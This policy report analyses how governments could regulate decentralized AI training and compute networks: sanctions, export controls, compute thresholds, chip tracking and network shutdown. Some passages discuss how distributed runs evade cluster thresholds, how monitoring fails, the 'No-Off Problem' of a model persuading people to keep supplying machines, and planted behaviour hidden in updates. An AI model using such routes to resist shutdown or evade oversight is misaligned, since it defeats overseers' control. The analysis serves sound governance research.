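Model repositories are most useful to a regulator before anyone has downloaded a model. Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with INTELLECT-1, Consilience and several conventionally trained models. All the versions they tested were on Hugging Face, so that company could have made every one of them harder to find. But Covenant's licence lets anyone republish its model, and the weights, at about 145 gigabytes, fit on a portable drive. Covenant also published versions saved during training, so removing the final version would have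 left usable earlier ones.

Hu and Rong point out that people publish altered versions of an open model within days of its release. A repository could compare new uploads with a list of known files, but altered weights wouldn't match exactly.

A repository's refusal to host a model is also less effective when contributors have complete copies they can publish elsewhere, as everyone in the Covenant-72B run did. Pluralis-8B's outside contributors had no complete copy, so a refusal would have mattered more there, though Pluralis could still have put the model on its own website.

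### How the sanctions affected Tornado Cash

The fall in Tornado Cash's use is the best available measurement of what happens when companies withdraw from a system that nobody can switch off. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, studied its use on Ethereum until December 2023. After the sanctions, average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, a drop of about 72% in total transactions.

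Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, followed three blockchains until June 2025 and report falls in deposits of more than 90% within a month. Their starting point for Ethereum seems too high. They give an average of more than 3,800 deposits a week before the fall, which would come to over 500,000 by August 2022, but their table counts only about 202,000 on Ethereum over the whole period. The averages from Brownworth and colleagues imply a total close to the table's, so 72% is probably the better estimate of the fall on Ethereum.

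The two studies also disagree about how much money stayed in the pools, which matters because larger pools hide their users better. Brownworth and colleagues found that many users withdrew their money at first, but deposits then built up again, and all except the largest type of pool held more on average after the sanctions than before. Cristodaro and colleagues say the Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months and kept shrinking. But in their own table, deposits minus withdrawals come to about 148,000 Ether in June 2025. That is only about a quarter below the 200,000 they give for the period before the sanctions, which fits better with a recovery.

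Neither study can separate the effect of companies' refusals from users' own fear of breaking the law, because the sanctions also prohibited Americans from using Tornado Cash. Cristodaro and colleagues had no similar unsanctioned service for comparison, and they couldn't see where former users went. Use of Tornado Cash also fell on two blockchains with weaker links to American companies. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the same wallets serve several blockchains and people often moved money through Ethereum first.

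Cristodaro and colleagues found no clear rebound in the three months after the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Users may have lost confidence, or found alternatives during the previous two and a half years.

Compute networks might lose fewer users than Tornado Cash under similar pressure. Every user who leaves Tornado Cash makes it less useful to the rest, but a rented GPU works just as well if half of the market's other customers leave. A collective training run is more vulnerable because it needs enough people contributing at the same time. If Covenant-72B had lost 72% of its average of 17 contributors per round, it would have had about five left.

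### Delay and exclusion on Ethereum

Some companies also refused to put Tornado Cash transactions on Ethereum's ledger. Specialist firms called builders choose the transactions for most blocks, and relays then offer the blocks to a validator. A new block is due every 12 seconds, so if one builder leaves out a transaction, another can include it in a later block.

Refusals were common in the months after the sanctions. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) reports that relays that claimed to obey the sanctions at first handled more than 80% of the blocks made through proposer-builder separation, though all of them let some sanctioned transactions through. MEV Watch, a tracking site cited by Blockworks, put the share of Ethereum blocks affected by such filtering at 79% at its peak and about 70% a month later.

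Most sanctioned transactions went through with only a short delay. *SoK* (2022), a survey of research on transaction ordering, reports a median wait of 14.93 seconds for sanctioned transactions and 8.87 seconds for others. It also found that no compliant relay adapted promptly when the Treasury changed its sanctions list on 8 November 2022. Compute providers that relied on automated blacklists could be similarly slow to update them.

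A simple calculation shows why a large majority can refuse without excluding anyone. If a share *p* of blocks leaves out a transaction, and the builders take turns at random, then

average wait = 12 seconds ÷ (1 − *p*)

| Share of blocks that leave it out | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12 seconds |
| 79% | 57 seconds |
| 99% | 20 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 100% | The transaction never gets in |

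Blockworks treats Ethereum as free of censorship while the share that censors stays below about 99%, which is reasonable if censorship means permanent exclusion. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (Spiesberger and Hartenstein, 2026) counts even a one-block delay as censorship, because a late bid in an auction is worthless. Orders on Akash stay open for about five minutes, so if a similar filter delayed a provider's bids by 20 minutes, the provider would lose nearly every job without anyone formally banning it.

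Validators could have turned the delays into complete exclusion by also rejecting blocks that contained sanctioned transactions. Martin Köppelmann, co-founder of the blockchain company Gnosis, warned that if a majority of validators did this, the chain would eventually be fully censored (Haig, *More Than Half of Ethereum Network is Excluding U.S.-Sanctioned Wallets*). Brownworth and colleagues saw no attempt to do so, and validators kept accepting blocks from builders that didn't filter out such transactions.

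The number of builders willing to include Tornado Cash transactions became very small. In August 2023, a US court upheld the sanctions, a decision that *Van Loon* later overturned. Later that month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks stopped including the transactions, according to Brownworth and colleagues. One firm, Titan Builder, then handled nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that the largest builders still included.

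The timing suggests that the ruling influenced builders, but the statistical evidence is mixed. Across all builders, the share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions fell about 18 percentage points below its trend, which only just passes a weak significance test. The fall is 79 points without Titan and one other builder that kept including the transactions, but leaving out the main exceptions would make any fall look larger.

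Titan doesn't seem to have included these transactions simply for the money, because blocks containing them brought in lower fees. A firm with other reasons for refusing to filter can keep a service available when its competitors withdraw, but users then depend on that firm.

Block building has since become more concentrated. Spiesberger and Hartenstein cite evidence that two builders made over 80% of Ethereum's blocks in 2024 and 2025. On BNB Smart Chain, a blockchain associated with the exchange Binance, only approved builders can offer blocks, according to *MEV in Binance Builder*. A regulator would therefore need to persuade fewer companies than there are participants.

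Developers can respond by changing the rules. A proposal called FOCIL, scheduled for Ethereum in late 2026, would have a committee list transactions that the next block must include. One willing member could then get a transaction included even if every large builder objected. Spiesberger and Hartenstein calculate that someone could bribe the whole committee to leave a transaction out for less than €2 per block. Their alternative would make builders publish the transactions they leave out, and the next builder would lose its entire reward if it didn't include them. They estimate this would make longer delays about ten times more expensive to buy.

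### Making access costly or impossible

Companies can make access to a network impossible only if they control every usable route to it. Otherwise they make access harder, for example by causing delays, lowering the price of tokens or forcing people to find another host.

As with identity checks, refusals work best against large jobs. Suppose cloud companies with 95% of the available B200s refuse a customer. Someone who wants one GPU for an afternoon can probably find it among the remaining 5%. Someone organising a run like Covenant-72B needs about 136 B200s at once for 80 days. If the remaining companies have only 100 free, the organiser can't start at that scale, even though no single company had the power to stop the run. The organiser could use fewer chips for longer, so the refusals might delay the run instead of preventing it.

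If most companies refuse to serve a sanctioned supplier, they may only reduce its profits. That can still serve a government's purpose if the sanctions are meant to limit someone's income. Such refusals do less to prevent a single dangerous use of a model, because the user may need only one willing company.

### The effect on lawful users

Pressure on companies also cuts off people whom nobody meant to exclude. Brownworth and colleagues give the example of someone who uses Tornado Cash to collect money for a surprise party without a friend seeing the payments. Cristodaro and colleagues argue that the sanctions stranded lawful users' money and pushed activity towards less visible services. A compute network would have similar problems. If Cloudflare had closed every account in the Covenant-72B run to exclude one sanctioned contributor, it would have stopped dozens of others from contributing.

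Governments could reduce this harm by giving companies narrower duties. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest blocking particular addresses, letting people recover their money, or admitting users who can show they meet certain conditions. For a compute network, a court could order Cloudflare to close one contributor's account, or Hugging Face to remove one model instead of everything the network has produced.

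Narrow duties require better information, because someone has to identify the excluded person's account. They may also be easier to evade, since that person can open another account under a different name. A general refusal to serve the network avoids both problems but harms everyone else on it. Narrow duties therefore suit sanctions on a few named people better than attempts to find smuggled chips, where the authorities often don't know whose account to close.

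The reaction to the August 2023 ruling suggests that companies cooperate more when they know what the law requires. Clear duties could also protect lawful customers, because a company unsure of its obligations may refuse anyone who looks risky. But clear duties won't be enough if a company faces a large fine for serving a prohibited customer and no penalty for refusing a lawful one. Customers would also need to know why a company refused them and have a quick way to appeal.

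## Controls on chips and computing clusters

Before a machine joins any network, governments can also control who buys advanced chips, where the chips go, and how many an owner can run in one place without registering them. These controls reduce the supply of chips that could join open networks, but they have much less effect on who uses a chip once it is running. The strongest proposals depend on hardware that nobody has built yet.

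### Export controls and remote use

American export controls require sellers to get a government licence before shipping advanced chips to certain countries, or to companies based there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the system, defines the restricted chips by their performance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the controls BIS imposed on China in 2022 and 2023 also cover the machines that make advanced chips. They therefore make it harder for China to buy chips and to produce its own.

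Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 despite export controls. That would be about 10% of the country's capacity for training AI, though higher estimates reach 40%. Smuggled shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000, according to Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. They usually pass through a shell company or distributor in a country that can import the chips legally.

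A company that can't buy advanced chips may be able to rent computing power from chips in a permitted country instead of smuggling them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 and 2014 that its rules didn't cover the sale of computing power over the internet, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). As BIS tightened its controls on China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this largely to data centres that rented the chips to Chinese companies.

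The November 2026 rule on remote access closes part of this gap, but only above a threshold of about 750 H100s. BIS (2026) presents it as a way to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips. The rule can apply long after a chip is sold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an owner who starts serving a restricted company may need a licence even if they had no part in the original export. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

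BIS also claims that renting chips to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023. National Law Review points out that this would surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia, which had reason to think the practice was lawful.

The rule fits a large data centre much better than an open rental market. An Akash provider with eight GPUs is far below the threshold. BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Independent providers on Akash don't normally do this. A tenant might connect several providers' machines for a single job, and it isn't clear whether those machines would then count as linked.

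### The bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would remove the legal doubt about the November 2026 rule by letting BIS license remote use of restricted chips as well as their shipment. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). As of late November, only the House had passed it, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026).

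Congress may deal with remote access through another bill, the AI Overwatch Act. It would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and includes provisions against Chinese companies using advanced chips in foreign data centres. On 3 December 2026, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that his was the last approval needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so both measures will probably become law, but neither had by that date.

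The Chip Security Act is the main proposal for tracking exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text that a House committee passed in March, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Software that checks a chip's location would qualify, but so would periodic audits of the building where the chip is meant to be, so the law could take effect without any change to the chips. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* says the Act would also require chipmakers to report credible signs that their products had gone to forbidden buyers.

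A third bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay people who report smuggling. The Senate has passed it and sent it to the House, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Eastland does not list it among the measures for the defence bill, and it doesn't appear to have become law.

### Thresholds for models and for clusters

Lawmakers can't supervise every computer, so they set thresholds. Thresholds for models are based on the total number of operations used in training, wherever they took place, while thresholds for clusters are based on the computing power available in one location, regardless of how the owner uses it.

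The table includes a treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) calls this treaty the most restrictive proposal in the literature. An "H100 equivalent" is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

| Rule | What it counts | Threshold | What happens above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training of a model | 10²⁵ FLOP | Safety testing and other duties | In force |
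| California's SB 53 | Training of a model | 10²⁶ FLOP | Duties to publish information and report incidents | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Training of a model | 10²⁶ FLOP | Reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | A cluster at a cloud company | 10²⁰ operations per second, with links above 100 gigabits per second | Reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
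| US remote-access rule | Computing power supplied to restricted companies | About 750 H100 equivalents | Export licence | In force |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Training of a model | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring | Proposed |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Training of a model | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | Proposed |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | A cluster | 16 H100 equivalents | Registration and monitoring | Proposed |

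If every site in a training run is equally fast, then

total training compute = number of sites × operations per second at each site × seconds of training

A cluster threshold limits only the speed of each site. The total can still grow if more sites join or the run lasts longer.

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 shows how a training run can exceed the treaty's threshold for monitoring while every cluster stays below its threshold for registration. Each node had eight H100s, half of what the treaty would allow without registration, so the owner of one node would not have had to register it. But up to 14 nodes trained at the same time, and the whole run used about 6×10²² FLOP, six times the monitoring threshold.

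Covenant-72B would have been easier to catch. Its contributors were each expected to have at least eight B200s, equivalent to about 18 H100s, so all of them would have had to register under the treaty. The treaty's cluster threshold is low enough to cover runs that need powerful servers, but it would miss some runs that can use smaller ones.

The revoked American order had a much larger gap. Its cluster threshold was roughly 100,000 H100s, and it applied only to machines linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, so machines connected over ordinary internet lines would never have counted as one cluster, however many there were.

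Rahman concludes from a simulation that a well-funded developer could exceed all the model thresholds now in law or proposed while keeping each site too small to require registration. The simulation extrapolates from published experiments to runs far larger than any that independent contributors have completed, so the conclusion is uncertain at the largest scales. Rahman recommends registering clusters by memory as well as speed, since memory limits the size of the model a site can hold. He also recommends tracking chips, using financial records to trace hardware, and encouraging whistleblowers.

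In Rahman's scenario, one developer hides its own machines. An open network has to recruit strangers, which usually means announcing the run, so a regulator may find it easily. But no participant owns enough hardware to have to register. A model threshold can fill that gap if the law requires someone, such as the coordinator, to add up the total compute and report it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own reports of training compute, with no independent technical way to check them. A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time. The paper gives a doubling time of about six months for frontier training compute, and cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶ FLOP.

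### Identifying a chip

Rules on computing clusters are easier to enforce if officials know where the chips are. Several proposals would let officials identify a chip, locate it or require its owner to renew a licence to use it.

| Control | Does it exist in late 2026? | Who could refuse or withdraw access | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Only in part | Sellers, regulators or networks that check the register | Earlier sales and unreported resales |
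| Attestation | Yes, on some recent data-centre GPUs | The chip's maker, or a network that demands proof | Chips without a suitable built-in key |
| Location check | Yes, for some of Nvidia's customers | Nvidia or a regulator | Chips without the software, and customers who use a chip remotely |
| Time-limited licence | No | Whoever issues the licences | Every chip already sold |

Under a chip registry, the maker or importer records each chip's serial number, buyer and address, and each later owner reports a sale or a move. An inspector can then compare the record with the machines in a building. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep such a record for every advanced chip exported from the United States. Rehman objects that the record would be optional, even though it could help officials enforce both today's controls and a future treaty. Malaysia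 plans a partial version that will require data centres to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

A serial number in a register doesn't help a network recognise a chip over the internet, because anyone can copy the number. Attestation solves this by giving each chip a secret key:

1. The maker builds a private key into the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
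2. Someone who wants to check the chip sends it a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it with the certificate.
4. The person checks both signatures, and can then look the chip up in a register.

The random number has to be new each time, or somebody could record one answer and send it again. Transformer reports that modern GPUs can already prove their identity this way and that companies use the feature commercially.

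A network could use attestation to keep out stolen or smuggled chips. Its validators would require every machine to identify its chip with a signed response, and would reject any chip on a list of missing ones. Validators have little reason to do this for a government, but customers on a rental market want to know that a supplier who advertises an H100 has one. Attestation could therefore spread for commercial reasons, and a court could then order a network that already uses it to reject chips on a list of stolen ones.

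Requiring the proof would exclude suppliers whose hardware can't produce it. Over half of the outside nodes in the Pluralis-8B run used gaming cards. If those cards couldn't produce the proof, the requirement would exclude many honest contributors along with any smugglers.

Attestation identifies a chip, but not who owns it or what it is used for. If the maker withdraws a chip's certificate, the chip fails attestation but still works, and its owner can move it to a network that doesn't require attestation.

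### Checking location by signal delay

Attestation also makes it possible to check roughly where a chip is. A server at a known location sends the chip a message and measures how long the signed answer takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go there and back, so

greatest possible distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. It could be in Malaysia or Indonesia, but not in China. If the answer takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,000 kilometres away, a range that includes much of China, or it could be nearby on a slow connection. A fast answer can therefore show that a chip is where it should be. Because a slow answer doesn't show that the chip was smuggled, an official would have to try again from other servers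 or send an inspector.

Nvidia has built a system of this kind. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it as optional software that would come first to Blackwell chips, while Nvidia studied ways to support older ones. A year after Nvidia introduced the software, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reported that "neoclouds" (smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States would have to run it so that BIS can audit where their chips are.

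The system, called Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the world had computing power equal to 15.7 million H100s, so the system probably covers around 1% of that total. Nvidia hasn't announced what will happen to customers who refuse or fail a check.

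One of the main disputes over the Chip Security Act was whether tracking can work on a large scale. Eastland reports that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called it untested and possibly infeasible. But according to an *MIT Technology Review* report relayed by Newsroom America, Nvidia privately told Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the requirements were technically feasible. Nvidia's decision to make its own software compulsory supports the view that they are, at least for customers who cooperate.

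On an open network, a location check shows where the supplier's hardware is but doesn't identify who is renting it. A GPU in Malaysia would pass even if a sanctioned company were using it from another country. The check is useful for finding smuggled hardware and enforcing embargoes on suppliers, but enforcing a rule about remote access also requires information about customers.

### Licences that run out

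A chip with a time-limited licence would stop working unless its owner kept renewing the licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design that counts computation instead of hours. The chip starts with an allowance and subtracts from it as it works. To get more, the owner sends the licence issuer a random number the chip has generated. The issuer signs a new allowance tied to that number, and the chip checks the signature against a public key stored permanently in its circuits. An old licence won't work again, because the next random number will be different.

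Engineers have proposed three ways to build this:

- **Many small locks.** Each of about 10,000 blocks on the chip checks the licence separately. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but each one is physically exposed.
- **One guard.** A separate processor in a sealed case controls everything that enters or leaves the chip. It is easier to protect, but a single successful attack defeats it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.
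- **The counters already on the chip.** The H100 can already count its own operations for debugging. This is the cheapest option and the easiest to tamper with, because nobody designed the counters to resist the chip's owner.

Licences would let governments stop a chip whether or not any validator, provider or coordinator agreed, because the chip would stop working when its licence expired. A registry or a location check only produces information that someone else has to act on, and on an open network that person may not want to. The licence issuer would still need evidence from elsewhere to know which chips to stop.

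The paper sorts proposals into four levels of readiness, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It rates counting computation on the chip as needing further research because nobody has a working prototype. It cites an estimate that the technology would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. If work began in early 2027, licences would cover enough chips to matter between mid-2032 and early 2035.

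The monitoring methods that are ready now, such as checking cloud billing records, depend on companies that open networks try to do without. In one set of tests, software distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, using signals such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has tested it systematically against customers who try to disguise their work, and it is less accurate when training is spread across several companies. Power meters can reveal a large cluster, but not whether it is training a model or simulating the climate. Little of this helps with monitoring an eight-GPU machine in its owner's workshop.

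A licence would not stop every attacker either. The paper argues that no chip can resist a determined government indefinitely, so chips should be tamper-evident, meaning that an inspector could tell if somebody had interfered with them. Nuclear inspectors use seals in a similar way. This standard suits a treaty whose members let inspectors in, but it offers less protection against an anonymous owner on an open network, because inspectors would not know where to find the chip.

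### Informants and inspections

Officials can also learn about hidden chips from informants. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay an informant between 10% and 30% of the fines that the government collects. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report, and employers couldn't punish workers for making one. National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*, a guide aimed at potential clients of a law firm, mentions an existing Justice Department reward programme that covers some breaches of export controls.

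Rewards become more effective as more people know about a violation. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A prohibited run that needed many suppliers would be hard to keep secret if the suppliers knew what they were part of. If each person has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 82% with 10 people but only 13% with 100. However, someone who rents out a GPU to an unknown key doesn't know what it is being used for, and so has nothing to report.

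The rewards also depend on the government being able to collect a fine. An employee of an American distributor could earn a great deal by reporting a smuggling scheme, but a contributor to a training run who reports an anonymous organiser with no traceable money might earn nothing. The bill would therefore probably do more to stop smugglers than to find the organisers of training runs.

Inspections can confirm what an informant or a location check suggests. Nvidia plans to visit customers after delivery to see whether the chips are still there. Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department could accept regular audits as a chip's only security mechanism. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, rightly objects that an owner who knows the date of a visit can prepare for it. Nuclear inspectors make some of their visits without warning for this reason.

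Inspections work best when there are only a few large sites. An inspector can account for 10,000 GPUs in one visit to a data centre, but would need up to 1,250 visits if the same number were spread across eight-GPU machines. Some of those machines would be in private homes, where an official may need a warrant. Location checks could reduce the work by showing which machines do not respond.

Governments could instead limit internet speeds to make training across many sites impractical, but this would be hard to justify. Rahman notes that current methods could in theory train large models over connections slower than 100 megabits per second. An effective limit would therefore have to slow ordinary home broadband, harming millions of people to obstruct a few training runs.

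### New chips, old chips and gaming cards

Kryś and colleagues argue that controls on chips still matter. The Covenant-72B training run supports their view because it relied on powerful B200 servers. A policy that keeps B200s out of a country also keeps most people there from contributing to such a run.

The argument is weaker for fine-tuning, which may need only one machine for a few weeks. Export controls that cut a country's chip supply by 90% still leave enough chips for many people to fine-tune models.

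Chips that people already own are a more lasting problem. Suppose, for illustration, that every new chip has a built-in licence from some date and that the world's computing power doubles each year. After *t* years, the older chips would provide 1/2ᵗ of the total, or about 6% after four years. That is reassuring if the aim is to keep uncontrolled networks far behind the leading companies.

If a dangerous capability needs a fixed amount of computing, it is much less reassuring that newer chips overtake older ones, because the older ones don't disappear. A thousandth of the computing power that existed in late 2025 equals about 15,700 H100s, some 50 times what Covenant-72B used in an average round. Owners will eventually discard these chips as they fail or cost too much to run, but that could take longer than the controls take to spread.

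Governments could include gaming cards in future controls. Pluralis-8B showed that such cards can contribute to training, although that run used only about a fifteenth of the compute of Covenant-72B. A registry would have to cover millions of people who only play games in order to include the few who might join a training run. The case for a registry will remain weak unless runs on consumer hardware become much larger.

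### The costs of tracking

A chip that reports its location to an American company, or needs an American licence to keep working, gives the United States power over other countries' computers. According to TRT World, China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether its location software could give secret access to Chinese systems, which Nvidia denies. The Chinese government also objected to the plan to put chip controls in the defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

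This suspicion extends beyond China. A hospital in an allied country might reasonably hesitate to rely on chips that a foreign official could switch off, or that a thief could disable after stealing the licence issuer's key. Kellerman asks whether the rest of the world can accept that risk. If many buyers decide they can't, they will look for chips from other makers, and American controls will cover less of the market. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that these controls are practical only while a few companies dominate chipmaking, and that their dominance may end around the time the necessary hardware is ready.

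Even controls that don't alter the chip hinder lawful trade. The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers smuggling more likely there. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States, which only have to accept reporting requirements. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore have to wait for permission to buy chips that an American competitor in the same city can import at once. Some of its customers will move to the American company, and an open network seeking independent owners in Malaysia will find fewer.

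How much privacy is lost depends on who owns the machine. A data centre's location is rarely secret, but a home computer's location shows where somebody lives. If a network required the same proof of location from every supplier, a leak could reveal the home region of the person behind a key. The checking server could limit the harm by confirming only that a chip is outside the embargoed countries and then deleting the measurements. That would be enough to enforce an embargo, but an investigator trying to recover a stolen GPU would want the address.

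## Stopping a whole network

Shutting down a network excludes everyone from it at once. A government that can do this doesn't need to know who owns a key, where a chip is or what a customer is computing. But it has to decide what to shut down, because a training run, the ledger that records payments, the finished model and the services built on that model can each survive without the others.

### Four things a government might stop

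| What to stop | What it needs in order to continue | Who can stop it | What is left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run | Enough machines at the same time, a way to exchange updates, and a person or program to choose them | The coordinator or validator, if there is one | The last saved copy of the model |
| The ledger | Enough computers that add blocks and run compatible software | Holders of upgrade keys on some networks; elsewhere, a large share of the block producers acting together | Past entries, and all the processors |
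| Copies of a finished model | One storage device | The owner of each device | Any copy that nobody finds |
| Use of a model at scale | Many GPUs, electricity and somebody to pay for both | Cloud companies, data centres and other GPU owners | Small-scale use on private machines |

A training run is the easiest of these to interrupt. Covenant-72B needed about 17 well-equipped contributors at a time, their online storage and a working validator. Losing any of these three would have stalled the run, though the contributors could have restarted it later from a saved copy.

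A ledger needs much less computing. On many blockchains that rely on stake, validators holding two-thirds of it must approve a block before it becomes final, so a group with slightly over a third can prevent approval by going offline. Bitcoin has no such minimum, so a handful of miners could keep it going, though very slowly at first. If Akash's ledger stopped, tenants couldn't take out new leases and providers wouldn't get paid. Programs already running on the providers' machines could continue until somebody disconnected them.

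A stored copy of a finished model needs no electricity, and Covenant-72B's weights fit on a portable drive, so no government could be confident of having found every copy.

Serving the same model to millions of people is much harder to hide. Kryś and colleagues argue that publishing a model's weights doesn't enable everyone to deploy it widely, because that takes specialised chips, usually in large clusters that most people can't afford. Governments can intervene at those clusters, but they would lose this option if a network with no central operator could run models for large numbers of users.

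### The No-Off Problem

Alexander Long of Pluralis named this difficulty in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), which also describes the kind of network he hopes to see. In it, contributors earn part-ownership of a model in proportion to the computing they supply, and receive credentials that let them use the model or sell access to it. The network splits the model among many machines and keeps spare copies of each piece. Assembling a complete copy should cost at least as much as training the model again. Otherwise, someone could run the model more cheaply in a data centre, and the credentials would lose their value.

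A few people can switch off a model in a data centre by cutting the power. On Long's network, the model would keep working as long as the remaining machines held all its pieces. To stop it, participants would have to disconnect at around the same time. Each would lose income by leaving, and newcomers would have to turn down the chance to replace them and earn that income. Long is most concerned about a model that can persuade people to keep supplying machines. A model could do this without being self-aware, either because its trainers wanted it to or because their attempts to control its behaviour had failed.

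How many machines have to leave depends on how the network stores the model. Suppose a network has 70 machines, and each leaves with probability *q*, independently of the others. If every machine holds the whole model, the chance that at least one copy remains is 1 − *q*⁷⁰. If the network instead splits the model into seven pieces and keeps ten copies of each, the chance that every piece remains is

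(1 − *q*¹⁰)⁷

| Chance that each machine leaves | A whole model remains, if every machine has one | All seven pieces remain, if each machine has one piece |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Almost 100% | 99% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 5% |
| 99% | 51% | Almost 0% |

A model split across machines is therefore much easier to destroy, provided the machines leave the network quickly. If they leave gradually, the remaining machines have time to copy the missing pieces.

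Long suggests an emergency measure for stopping a run during training. A government could register many machines and deliberately submit bad updates. On a network that checks a sample of updates and confiscates a deposit for each bad one it finds,

expected loss of deposits = number of bad updates × chance of a check × deposit

If the government submitted 10,000 bad updates, each with a $1,000 deposit and a 10% chance of being checked, it would expect to lose $1 million, plus any entry fees. Most governments could afford that to stop a dangerous model. But such sabotage can achieve less as a network gets better at rejecting bad updates. Long thinks that if checks became nearly perfect and took few resources, the only remaining option might be physical, such as cutting communications.

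He still believes collective training would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI, for several reasons:

- **Less concentrated power.** If schools everywhere relied on AI tutors from a few companies, those companies could shape how children understood politics and economics. Many contributors would own a collective model.
- **Less racing.** Companies cut corners on safety because they fear that rivals will get ahead. Long expects them to cooperate if pooled computing produces better models than any company can train alone.
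- **Access for smaller countries.** A country that couldn't afford to train a leading model could contribute computing and own part of one.
- **Public training methods.** Users would know the data and algorithms, so they could look for behaviour that somebody had planted.
- **Control over changes.** Nobody could take the weights away and remove the safeguards in private, because any change would need other participants' agreement.

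Two of these arguments are weaker than the rest. A contributor could hide planted behaviour in an update, so making the methods public wouldn't remove that danger, contrary to what Long claims. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet might miss such behaviour. The argument about racing depends on developers joining one network, but they could just as easily build several and compete.

Several of the benefits also depend on a network becoming large enough to train leading models. Long compares Bitcoin's average power use in 2022, about 17 gigawatts, with the 0.24 gigawatts needed to run 350,000 H100s, roughly the number Meta planned to have by the end of 2024. As with Epoch AI's comparison, the weakness is that Bitcoin's machines can't train models.

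If no one could copy the model, participants would have more reason to keep the network running, because the model would exist nowhere else. But if enough of them left, the model would be lost, whereas Covenant-72B's published weights would remain available.

No network yet has all the features Long describes. The 2026 run by his own company, Pluralis, was easy to stop because only the company's machines held the first and last stages of the model.

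### Nobody to order, or nobody able to obey

Hu and Rong divide their "governance vacuum" into an accountability gap, where nobody can find a responsible party, and an incapacitation gap, where the party found can't change the system. Tornado Cash's pools are an example of the second gap.

Ordinary regulation fails in either case. According to Hu and Rong, it requires a government to identify someone who can understand an order and change the system by obeying it. The government must also have authority over that person and be able to detect whether they are complying.

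Both gaps are real, but most of the networks that train AI models still have administrators who can act:

| System | Who could receive an order | Could they stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2's training run | Prime Intellect | Yes, by switching off the machines that updated the model |
| Pluralis-8B's training run | Pluralis | Yes, by switching off its own stages |
| Covenant-72B's training run | The validator's operator | Yes, by refusing to merge updates, unless another validator took over |
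| Published copies of Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | No |
| Bittensor's ledger | Holders of the upgrade keys | Probably, by changing the software |
| Akash's rental market | Individual providers | Only their own machines |
| Spore.fun's AI agents | The people who launched them | No, according to Hu and Rong |

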